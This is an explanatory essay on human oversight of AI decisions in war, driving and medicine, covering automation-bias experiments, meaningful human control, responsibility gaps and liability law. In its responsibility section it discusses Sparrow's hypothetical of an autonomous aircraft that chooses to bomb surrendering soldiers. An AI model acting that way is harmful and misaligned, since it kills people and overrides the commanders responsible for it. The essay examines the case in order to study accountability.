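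In those rounds, wrong AI advice led cadets to change a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

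The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but we can infer very little about under-reliance from these figures. "Rejected" only means that participants didn't change their answer, and judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with them from the start. Someone who correctly answered "friendly" and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting its advice.

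The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. The description had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment, but paying attention to testing is a good habit outside it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. They also took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before chatbots made AI's mistakes familiar to many people.

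People did far worse when they couldn't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but its answers were in fact random.

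| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The participants took some care over their decisions. They were more reluctant to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy, and those who changed their minds had been less confident in their first answers. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Following the robot would have made sense if those ratings had been correct, but the participants were wrong to assume that it was good at the task. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, since people reversed their identifications 67.9% of the time for a humanoid and 65.1% for a machine that answered in a text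 box.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3%, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, including those in which the robot was right, while the cadets' figure also covers wrong advice that matched their own first answer. Still, it probably matters a great deal that cadets who doubted the AI could look at the tail again, while Holbrook's participants couldn't recheck a symbol after it disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military targeting, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

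### Advice about what is right

Many moral decisions, unlike identifying an aircraft as friendly or not, have no agreed answer to score the human reviewer against. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators and decided whether to attack based on the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a cautious AI.

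The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either version of the AI. A designer who makes the software a little more aggressive can therefore change whom the operators attack, even though the operators make every decision themselves. This influence isn't necessarily a sign of over-reliance, because nobody can say which of the cadets' decisions were wrong.

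AI may reduce people's sense of responsibility only slightly. In the group's next experiment, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 36 cadets and officers rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.1 with AI and 75.2 without it, and 70.8 when they had four seconds to decide compared with 73.3 when they had 15. Participants attacked in about 60% of the difficult cases, and the researchers reported no significant effect of either AI or time pressure on how often they attacked.

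More time may not prevent automation bias either. *Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment with military cadets and officers in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations more often when they had AI support, but time pressure didn't increase the effect. However, in an earlier study that Salatino and colleagues cite, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions were worse at spotting the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. So a longer deadline is probably worth having, but it won't help people who don't know what errors to look for.

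Moral advice can also sway people without settling their judgement. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) asked US military cadets to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' after three months of working with a robot or human adviser. About half shifted their judgement when the adviser recommended the option that did the most overall good. Most of those cadets shifted again, often back to their original view, when advised to protect civilians. Whoever chose which argument the cadets heard last would therefore have considerable influence over their final judgement.

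Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust depends on someone being able to tell whether the machine's output was correct, and that in many real decisions nobody can, because the goals and options are unsettled. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which path to take in a storm. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The AI was reliable about distance, but the hiker needed to think about whether distance was what mattered.

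That is a good objection to using reliance scores as the only test of oversight, but the scores are still useful. A hospital can measure how often doctors spot a bad estimate of a patient's risk. However, a doctor who catches every bad estimate but never questions the 5% risk threshold for discharge oversees only the factual half of the decision.

### Supervisors with little to do

A person who only watches may gradually stop feeling involved. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an experiment in which participants changed a simulated aircraft's course to avoid conflicts with other traffic. The researchers varied how much of the task was automated and asked participants to estimate the delay between pressing a button and seeing the result. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they feel they caused the outcome. Participants' estimates grew longer as automation increased,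 which suggests that they felt less like the cause of what happened.

This was in a flight simulator, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers are. But the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had a safety operator behind the wheel, and the NTSB found that the operator had been distracted by a phone. The job required the operator to sit through long stretches of uneventful driving and then react within seconds. A company that relies on safety operators needs evidence that people can do this.

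Longer-term effects are harder to test. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes two worries. The first is that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the machine when things go wrong. The second is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", in which soldiers may lose the ability to make difficult ethical decisions if software makes those decisions for them. The Belgian ratings give the first worry some support, although feeling less responsible isn't the same as taking less care. Short experiments provide little evidence about the second, because moral skill presumably takes years to lose. Deskilling matters most where a person is supposed to take over when the machine fails, since that person will get less practice as the machine improves.

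### Meaningful human control

A person who can switch a machine off may still have very little control over it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*. The first, *tracking*, requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a soldier surrenders, the reason for attacking him disappears, so the weapon should stop. The second, *tracing*, requires that the machine's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the machine can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

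A machine could meet both conditions without human supervision, and having an officer approve every target would not ensure that it met either.

A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing. The reason to stop for a school bus is that children may cross, and the car didn't respond to that reason. Tracing looks easier, because Waymo's engineers can find out how the software treats buses and change it, though a passenger in the back seat can't do either.

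The British liver score is less clear. Its implausible predictions for cancer patients reflected a quirk of its models rather than anyone's reasons. The score can be traced to the committee that designed it and the health service that runs it. But tracing also requires understanding. It is doubtful that anyone understood the score well enough while it was passing over cancer patients, and Sarah Meredith's doctors were in no position to supply that understanding.

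The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia shows that a system can also meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, someone with access to Russian records could easily trace the attack to the operators who chose the gas station. The drone also did roughly what they wanted until it crashed. It fails the tracking condition only because the *relevant moral* reasons include the lives of the people near its target, and the software couldn't respond to those reasons.

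That verdict seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". A hospital manager's reasons for freeing a bed may conflict with a frightened patient's reasons for staying in it, and the tracking condition doesn't specify whose should prevail. It also doesn't specify how reliable the tracking has to be. A car that stops for 999 out of 1,000 school buses responds to the reason for stopping far better than one that stops for half of them, but parents may still think it isn't under control.

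Critics also doubt that human overseers can understand the machine. *Who is controlling whom?*, which examines AI in security decisions, points out that faster systems tend to be harder to understand, and warns that overseers could become "moral scapegoats" for an AI's mistakes. It also considers the opposite arrangement, in which the AI is the controller and a person still carries out any action that might take a life.

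This is attractive if "controlling" means that software can warn a soldier who is about to fire on the wrong position. Ramos wanted something similar after his platoon shot two of its own men. It is much less attractive if the software gives orders, because the soldier would then fire based on a judgement he could not examine, which is the same problem with the roles reversed.

### Judgement or a signature

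Oversight adds most when the person has information the machine lacks. A doctor examining a patient can notice that the patient is confused, or learn that he lives alone. A commander can telephone a unit near the target. But a commander who sees only the picture the software has already classified may repeat the software's mistake.

What the screen shows also affects people's decisions. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), an earlier paper by the Belgian group, cites an experiment in which people made fewer correct decisions with imperfect software that recommended what to do than with software that only supplied information. For a strike, this suggests showing the operator where the civilians are rather than the word "attack". Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time, which would at least keep people from favouring an argument because they saw it last.

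Some popular remedies are less certain to work. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, but their participants had to commit to an answer first, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and count seven in which attempts to improve reliance worked, five in which they made it worse and six in which they had no clear effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about experienced doctors or officers.

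People also need real alternatives and permission to use them. Benk and Sokol argue that when software offers a single output to accept or reject, the AI effectively makes the choice. A doctor who can order another test or keep the patient overnight can contribute more than one who can only click "confirm". But the same doctor will contribute very little if rejecting the software's output always requires a written justification while approving it takes one click.

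Human judgement is often most useful well before the individual decision. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets generated by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, officers could have spent much longer on each target and still have approved people whom a stricter rule would have excluded. Commanders had time to debate how much confidence to require, just as a hospital has time to debate its 5% threshold.

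The same applies to a robotaxi outside a school. Nobody can usefully approve its braking, and a passenger who grabs the wheel may make things worse. But people at the company can decide weeks in advance how slowly it should pass a line of parked cars at drop-off time, and they can ask parents and teachers first.

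## Who is responsible when such a decision does harm?

Suppose a robotaxi company consults the parents and sets a careful speed for drop-off time, but one of its cars still kills a child. The family will want to know why it happened, whether anyone deserves blame and who will pay. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. An insurer may pay the family even if nobody ever explains the crash, and engineers may explain it fully and find that no one did anything wrong.

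Philosophers have mostly argued about blame. A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine does harm and no one seems fairly to blame, because no person chose or could foresee what it did. The possibility of such a gap matters for trust because a machine cannot make amends. Pedestrians and civilians never agreed to the risk, so they have little reason to trust an arrangement in which nobody has to answer to them for the harm. The people who run the machine would also have less reason to be careful.

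### How a learning machine weakens blame

Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap*. It is fair to blame people for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions help determine whether the user or the manufacturer is to blame. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are to blame, because they knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no user expects that.

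Machines that learn complicate this division. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's managers didn't instruct it to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designers can't remove them all in advance.

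Another of Matthias's examples is less convincing. A program diagnoses lung cancer in rural clinics that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, which frighten healthy people and cost them money. Matthias thinks nobody can fairly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the clinics knew about this limitation. But the designers foresaw false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. They can answer for that choice even though they couldn't predict which patients would get a false alarm, just as a drug company can't predict which patients will have a side effect.

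Much of the debate is about whether people can be blamed for an error if they could foresee only that kind of error, or whether they must have been able to foresee the particular one. Errors are also easier to foresee in most robotaxis and medical programs because, unlike the lift, they don't keep learning while they work. Their makers retrain them and can test each new version before releasing it.

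Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a case in which testing might not help. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to charge here:

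1. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets isn't just an inaccurate gun, and the commander did not control its choice.
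3. The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering. The army could dismantle the aircraft, but nobody would feel that they had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what their reasons were.

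Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that when a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, and the commander is responsible. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia was a weapon of this kind, so its operators are to blame for the three deaths.

### Did someone accept the risk?

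Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make real choices but are too immature to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings they committed, although he did not control each shot. Similarly, someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. By the same reasoning, the generals and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise attributes any accountability gap created by AI to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not to the technology.

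This reply is very good when the danger was obvious. It is weaker when an army has tested a weapon for years and has good grounds to expect that it will spare people who surrender, because that case differs from Kony's, who wanted unjust killings.

In such cases, Simpson and Müller ask how reliable a system has to be, which they call its *tolerance level*. Engineers build a bridge to carry certain loads in certain weather. They are to blame if it collapses because they put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. With some products, a single failure can't show which of these has happened. For example, one patient hallucinating after taking a malaria drug doesn't show whether the drug meets its standard.

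The hospital sent the pneumonia patient home with an estimated 3% risk, and her case alone can't show that the estimate was wrong either. But if 80 in every 1,000 patients with that estimate became dangerously ill, the supplier or the hospital should have noticed.

Simpson and Müller concede that their approach leaves a "blameworthiness" gap, since some people will die even though everyone met the standard. They think it matters more whether the standard distributes the risk fairly, and that governments must regulate it. That seems right, but it is harder to accept for weapons than for bridges, because most people at risk from a bridge also use it. A farmer living near a rocket launcher gains nothing from the drone that might hit his truck.

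### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he missed a solution. As a condition of holding office, a president or general could sign a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to take the blame and the punishment for whatever the weapons do. Someone who faced prison for a robot's war crime would presumably insist on thorough testing. If nobody were willing to sign, the army shouldn't use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens point out that navies already blame captains for what their officers do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to the captain.

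The weakness of this proposal is that agreeing to be punished doesn't make anyone guilty. If a man volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence, the arrangement may be fair to him, but the brother's victim has not received justice. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people can be blamed for harm they didn't cause, and that some fair retribution is better than none. Their idea works better for duties other than accepting punishment. For example, a minister can properly promise to explain a disaster, compensate the victims and resign, whoever caused it.

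A captain also knows the crew from training them and can remove a dangerous officer. A president who signs for 10,000 drones doesn't know them in that way, and presidents rarely go to prison for what their armies do. The handler Wood describes, who knows the system and is allowed to refuse to use it, would be better suited to sign, provided the handler could refuse in practice.

### Could a gap be harmless?

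A few philosophers think some responsibility gaps would do no harm, or would even be welcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. Whichever she chooses, she fails someone, and she may feel guilty for years although she did nothing wrong. She could pass the decision to a colleague, but then the colleague would carry the burden. If she passes it to a machine, perhaps nobody has to carry it, as long as everyone accepts that nobody is responsible. Danaher claims only that this is *sometimes* an advantage.

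In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps need not be a problem. Champagne answers in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap already implies that something is missing. This objection is mostly about wording, and Königs could avoid it by using a word other than “gap”.

The better objection to Danaher is that people decide how the machine ranks patients. A program that counts the years of life saved will choose the 50-year-old almost every time, and the people who told it to count years made that choice. The British liver score spared doctors from choosing between their patients, but it left Sarah Meredith with nobody to appeal to. A hospital can spare its doctors that choice without creating a responsibility gap if a named committee sets the rule and has to defend it to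 patients.

### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

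People thought the bombing equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but on average still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, so they didn't find the idea of a responsible machine absurd. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, and the combined responsibility of pilot and general was about the same in both cases.

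In Kneer and Christen's study, a general who sent an AI got more of the blame than one who sent a human pilot, but he was also the only person left in the story. They write in their conclusion that people partly excuse the commander when an AI is involved, but their results show this only when he is compared with the human pilot. The study used one story about an obvious war crime, and participants had no institution to blame, such as the manufacturer or the ministry that bought the aircraft.

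Institutions are usually involved in real accidents, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that they often escape blame. She studied accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, even when they had limited control over what the system did. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Her evidence is a set of case histories, so it can't show how often this happens.

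The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a well-documented example. Uber's test car detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, to avoid false alarms, and had switched off the manufacturer's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Federal investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

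In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But people at Uber had decided to give one person a boring job that needed constant attention, and no court convicted anyone for that decision. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

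### Roads

Britain has chosen nearly the opposite approach for ordinary users. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone in a self-driving car who could take over. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act that covers offences, this person isn't guilty of an offence that results from how the car drives itself. If the car takes a bend too fast and hands over control just before it crashes, the user is still protected, unless they then drive worse than a careful and competent driver would. The protection ends if the car signals the user to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. It never covers the user's own condition, so a drunk user can still commit an offence. It also wouldn't have helped Vasquez, because it applies only to cars the government has authorised as self-driving, and hers was a test vehicle.

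According to *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, responsibility will probably move to the manufacturer or, for vehicles with no user-in-charge, to the operator that oversees them. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to hide or falsify safety information. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out which company was at fault, because the car's insurer pays first under a 2018 Act and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, as Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) explains.

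According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the Act also requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The first requirement is harder to meet, because average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Suppose that over some distance average drivers injure 100 people and careful, competent ones injure 60. A self-driving fleet that injures 80 would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but it would fail the first requirement.

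Nobody knows yet how regulators will measure this. The detailed principles were still in draft in September 2026, when *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport industry group ITS UK, supported them. The principles cover anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users as well as obeying traffic rules, so a car that passed a school at the legal limit could still fail to meet them.

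In the United States, juries often divide the blame. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

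In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, about $43 million of it from Tesla, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but it doesn't bind juries in other cases.

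### Hospitals

A patient harmed by a clinical program can usually bring two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, she must show that a doctor or hospital fell below the standard of reasonable care and that this caused her harm. In a product liability claim, she must show that the program was defective, for example because of a dangerous design or a missing warning, but she often doesn't need to show that its maker was careless.

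Negligence law compares the doctor with other doctors. If most of them would have kept the pneumonia patient in hospital, her doctor can't easily defend himself by saying that the program recommended discharge. If he ignores a correct but unusual recommendation and does what most doctors do, he is fairly safe from liability even if she is harmed as a result. So the law encourages doctors to follow a program mainly when it agrees with normal practice. This will change if using the program becomes normal practice, because ignoring it could then be negligent. A hospital can itself be negligent too, for instance if it uses a program on patients very different from those in the tests.

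The claim against the maker has different problems. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and federal approval blocks many claims about the highest-risk medical devices. A maker also normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. There may also be no defect. If the 3% estimate was accurate, the dispute is about the 5% cutoff, and the supplier and the hospital can each blame the other for it. The patient has to prove which of them was at fault without being able to examine how the program works.

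### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with several of these problems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985, which didn't make clear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

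The maker is now also liable after the sale for harm caused by updates or by missing security updates, as long as it controls them. Courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning, and under the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's lift company could therefore no longer escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings, at least if the lift had injured someone. The directive settles only who pays, which is a much easier question than who deserves blame.

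Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise. In many countries, it can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Companies may often use this defence when the AI is opaque.

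The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless uses of AI, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

### War

In war, the law concentrates on punishing individuals, and it is hard to apply to machines. Under *command responsibility*, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. But a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander was directly guilty, usually by proving that they intended to attack civilians or knew that the weapon would hit them. Some courts have accepted recklessness as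 enough, but an honest mistake is not a war crime.

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation when they violate the laws of war, even if no soldier is guilty. Legally, this leaves no gap in responsibility, since the state that launched the drone is responsible. In practice, the claim for compensation usually belongs to the victim's government, and foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits over what their forces do in war.

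It can be hard to hold anyone responsible even when humans make the decisions. In October 2015 an American aircraft with a human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because it concluded that they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. It offered the families of the dead condolence payments of about $6,000 each. An autonomous weapon could make such outcomes more common, because even fewer people would know what it was about to hit.

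*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that the legal framework needs rethinking, and that armies mostly combine people with AI rather than replace them. If so, there will usually be several people to question. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) similarly treats every person and decision on the way to an attack as a place where accountability can apply or fail. The drone's makers, the officer who accepted its error rate and the commander who sent it to a farming district could all have to explain themselves, even if none of them committed a crime. For that to happen, records must exist and the government must be willing to open them.

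### People without a remedy

Civilians harmed by a foreign army are the largest group with no reliable legal remedy. The families in Zaporizhzhia can't realistically sue Russia in a Russian court, and the operators will face trial only if Ukraine or an international court takes them into custody.

Patients can also be left without one when the software works exactly as its designers intended. An accurate program with a questionable threshold may not be defective, and a public body's decision about how to share out livers isn't necessarily negligent. Even if a court agreed that the liver score was unfair, a family might be unable to prove that it caused a death. Suppose that 40 of 100 similar patients get a liver in time under the existing score, and that 60 would have got one under a fairer score. The fairer score would have saved 20 of the 60 who die waiting. Each family can show only a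 one-in-three chance that their relative was one of those 20, and civil courts normally require proof that this is more likely than not. All 60 claims could therefore fail, even though the existing score caused 20 deaths.

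## Can designers build moral values into the machine's decisions?

Legal remedies come after the harm, if at all, but designers can try to prevent some harm by giving a machine moral values to apply before it acts. The planners that divide risk among road users do this with a weighted formula. For weapons, delivery robots and battlefield medicine, researchers have tried rules, logic, training and imitation. All four methods need people to supply the moral content in some form, and they tend to fail when that content doesn't fit the situation.

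### A filter that blocks forbidden acts

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor permits or vetoes attacks proposed by another part of a weapon's software. It uses what the sensors have detected and how much the target matters to the mission to check each proposal against rules that people have written from the laws of war and the army's own orders. The attack can go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one order calls for it. The governor then compares weapons and firing positions to find an option that keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion.

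Arkin's team tested a prototype governor in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in which US forces watched Taliban fighters gather at a cemetery and held their fire. The governor also blocked the attack, because it had a rule against striking so close to a cultural site.

A veto is a sensible default for a weapon, since a drone doesn't fire when no order covers its situation. But it is a poor default for a car, because stopping suddenly on a motorway is also a decision and may kill the driver behind.

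The governor's main weakness is that it depends on the sensors. If they report a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher, the attack breaks no rule that the governor can detect. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, add that systems built from explicit rules are in general easy to interpret but cope badly with situations their designers didn't have in mind.

### Deduction from a moral theory

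In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) has a computer derive its verdicts from one principle, so nobody has to write a rule for each case. The principle, Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, tells people to act only on principles that everyone could follow. The input is a *maxim*, which combines circumstances, an act and a goal. For example, someone who is short of cash (the circumstances) might falsely promise to repay a loan (the act) to get money easily (the goal).

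In Singh's version, a maxim is wrong if its goal would fail once everyone acted on it. If everyone made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending and nobody would get the money. The theorem prover Isabelle, which searches for proofs and checks each step, applies this test in a formal logic of obligation. The output classifies the act as prohibited, permissible or obligatory, and Isabelle can list the facts used in the proof.

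The system can make some fairly subtle distinctions. It proves that lying is wrong but joking is not. A lie works only if someone believes it, and nobody would believe a statement that everyone lied about, whereas a joke can still amuse people who know it is false.

The proofs are correct, but they apply only to the maxim someone typed in. A man called John Doe could write his own name into the circumstances, so that the maxim lets only people called John Doe lie for money. That maxim would pass the test, because too few people would be lying to destroy everyone's trust. Singh accepts that the system can't yet tell which circumstances are morally relevant. People also have to supply the facts, including the fact that nobody would believe a lie if everyone lied.

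Even a well-chosen maxim can leave the important question unanswered. Hospitals could free beds by all discharging patients whose risk was below 5%, or by all using a 10% threshold instead. The test would presumably permit both policies, so the hospital would still have to choose a threshold.

### Learning from a moral judge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tries to avoid committing the machine to a single moral theory. In the paper's example, a robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. It could knock people on the bridge into the river, and anyone in the river will drown unless the robot rescues them.

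The robot learns to make deliveries by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards. A separate ethics module takes in morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" or "someone is in the water", and applies *default rules*, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. The first fact creates a duty not to push anyone into the water, and the second creates a duty to attempt a rescue. If the robot can't do both, a priority order determines which duty it follows.

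The output is a set of duties that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. A "shield" can enforce the first duty by removing forbidden moves from the robot's options, while a separately trained network carries out rescues.

The robot may start without one of these rules and deliver its package while someone drowns. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells the robot it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the module adds the rule. Dargasz reports that a prototype learned its duties this way and acted on them. But the prototype's judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments can't show what would happen with human judges who disagree.

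A fixed priority order can also go badly wrong. Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranks rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would call that killing someone. The order also ignores how many people are affected and how likely a rescue is to succeed, a weakness that Dargasz discusses. A robot that always put rescue first would push three people into the river for a 10% chance of saving one.

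### Copying a chosen medic

The fourth method starts with how a person makes decisions. In battlefield triage, a medic decides whom to treat first when there isn't enough care for everyone, and experienced medics often disagree. DARPA (2022), the US military's advanced research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment to build algorithms for such decisions. It also wanted to score how closely an algorithm matched a human decision-maker and use that score to predict whether people would trust the algorithm.

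The programme describes medics by measurable attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage cases covering six of these attributes. Each case offers choices that show a high or low level of an attribute.

| Attribute | What a high level means |
|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception might work better |
| Fairness | Considers only medical need and urgency |
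| Risk aversion | Avoids options that could go badly wrong |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient when another arrives |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who are not to blame for what happened |
| Utilitarianism | Does the most good overall |

To build a medic's profile, researchers present short dilemmas, each designed to bring out one attribute. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, represent the answers as a probability distribution, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives won't do so every time. They then compare the medic's distribution with the AI's, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each kind of choice for the medic and the AI, and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

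½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a medic chooses to save the most lives 80% of the time and an AI does so 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.07.

This measures how similar habits are, but similar habits may not produce similar decisions. Suppose a medic favours the larger number in cases 1 to 5 out of ten, and an AI does so in cases 6 to 10. Both do so half the time, so their divergence is 0, even though they disagree about every case.

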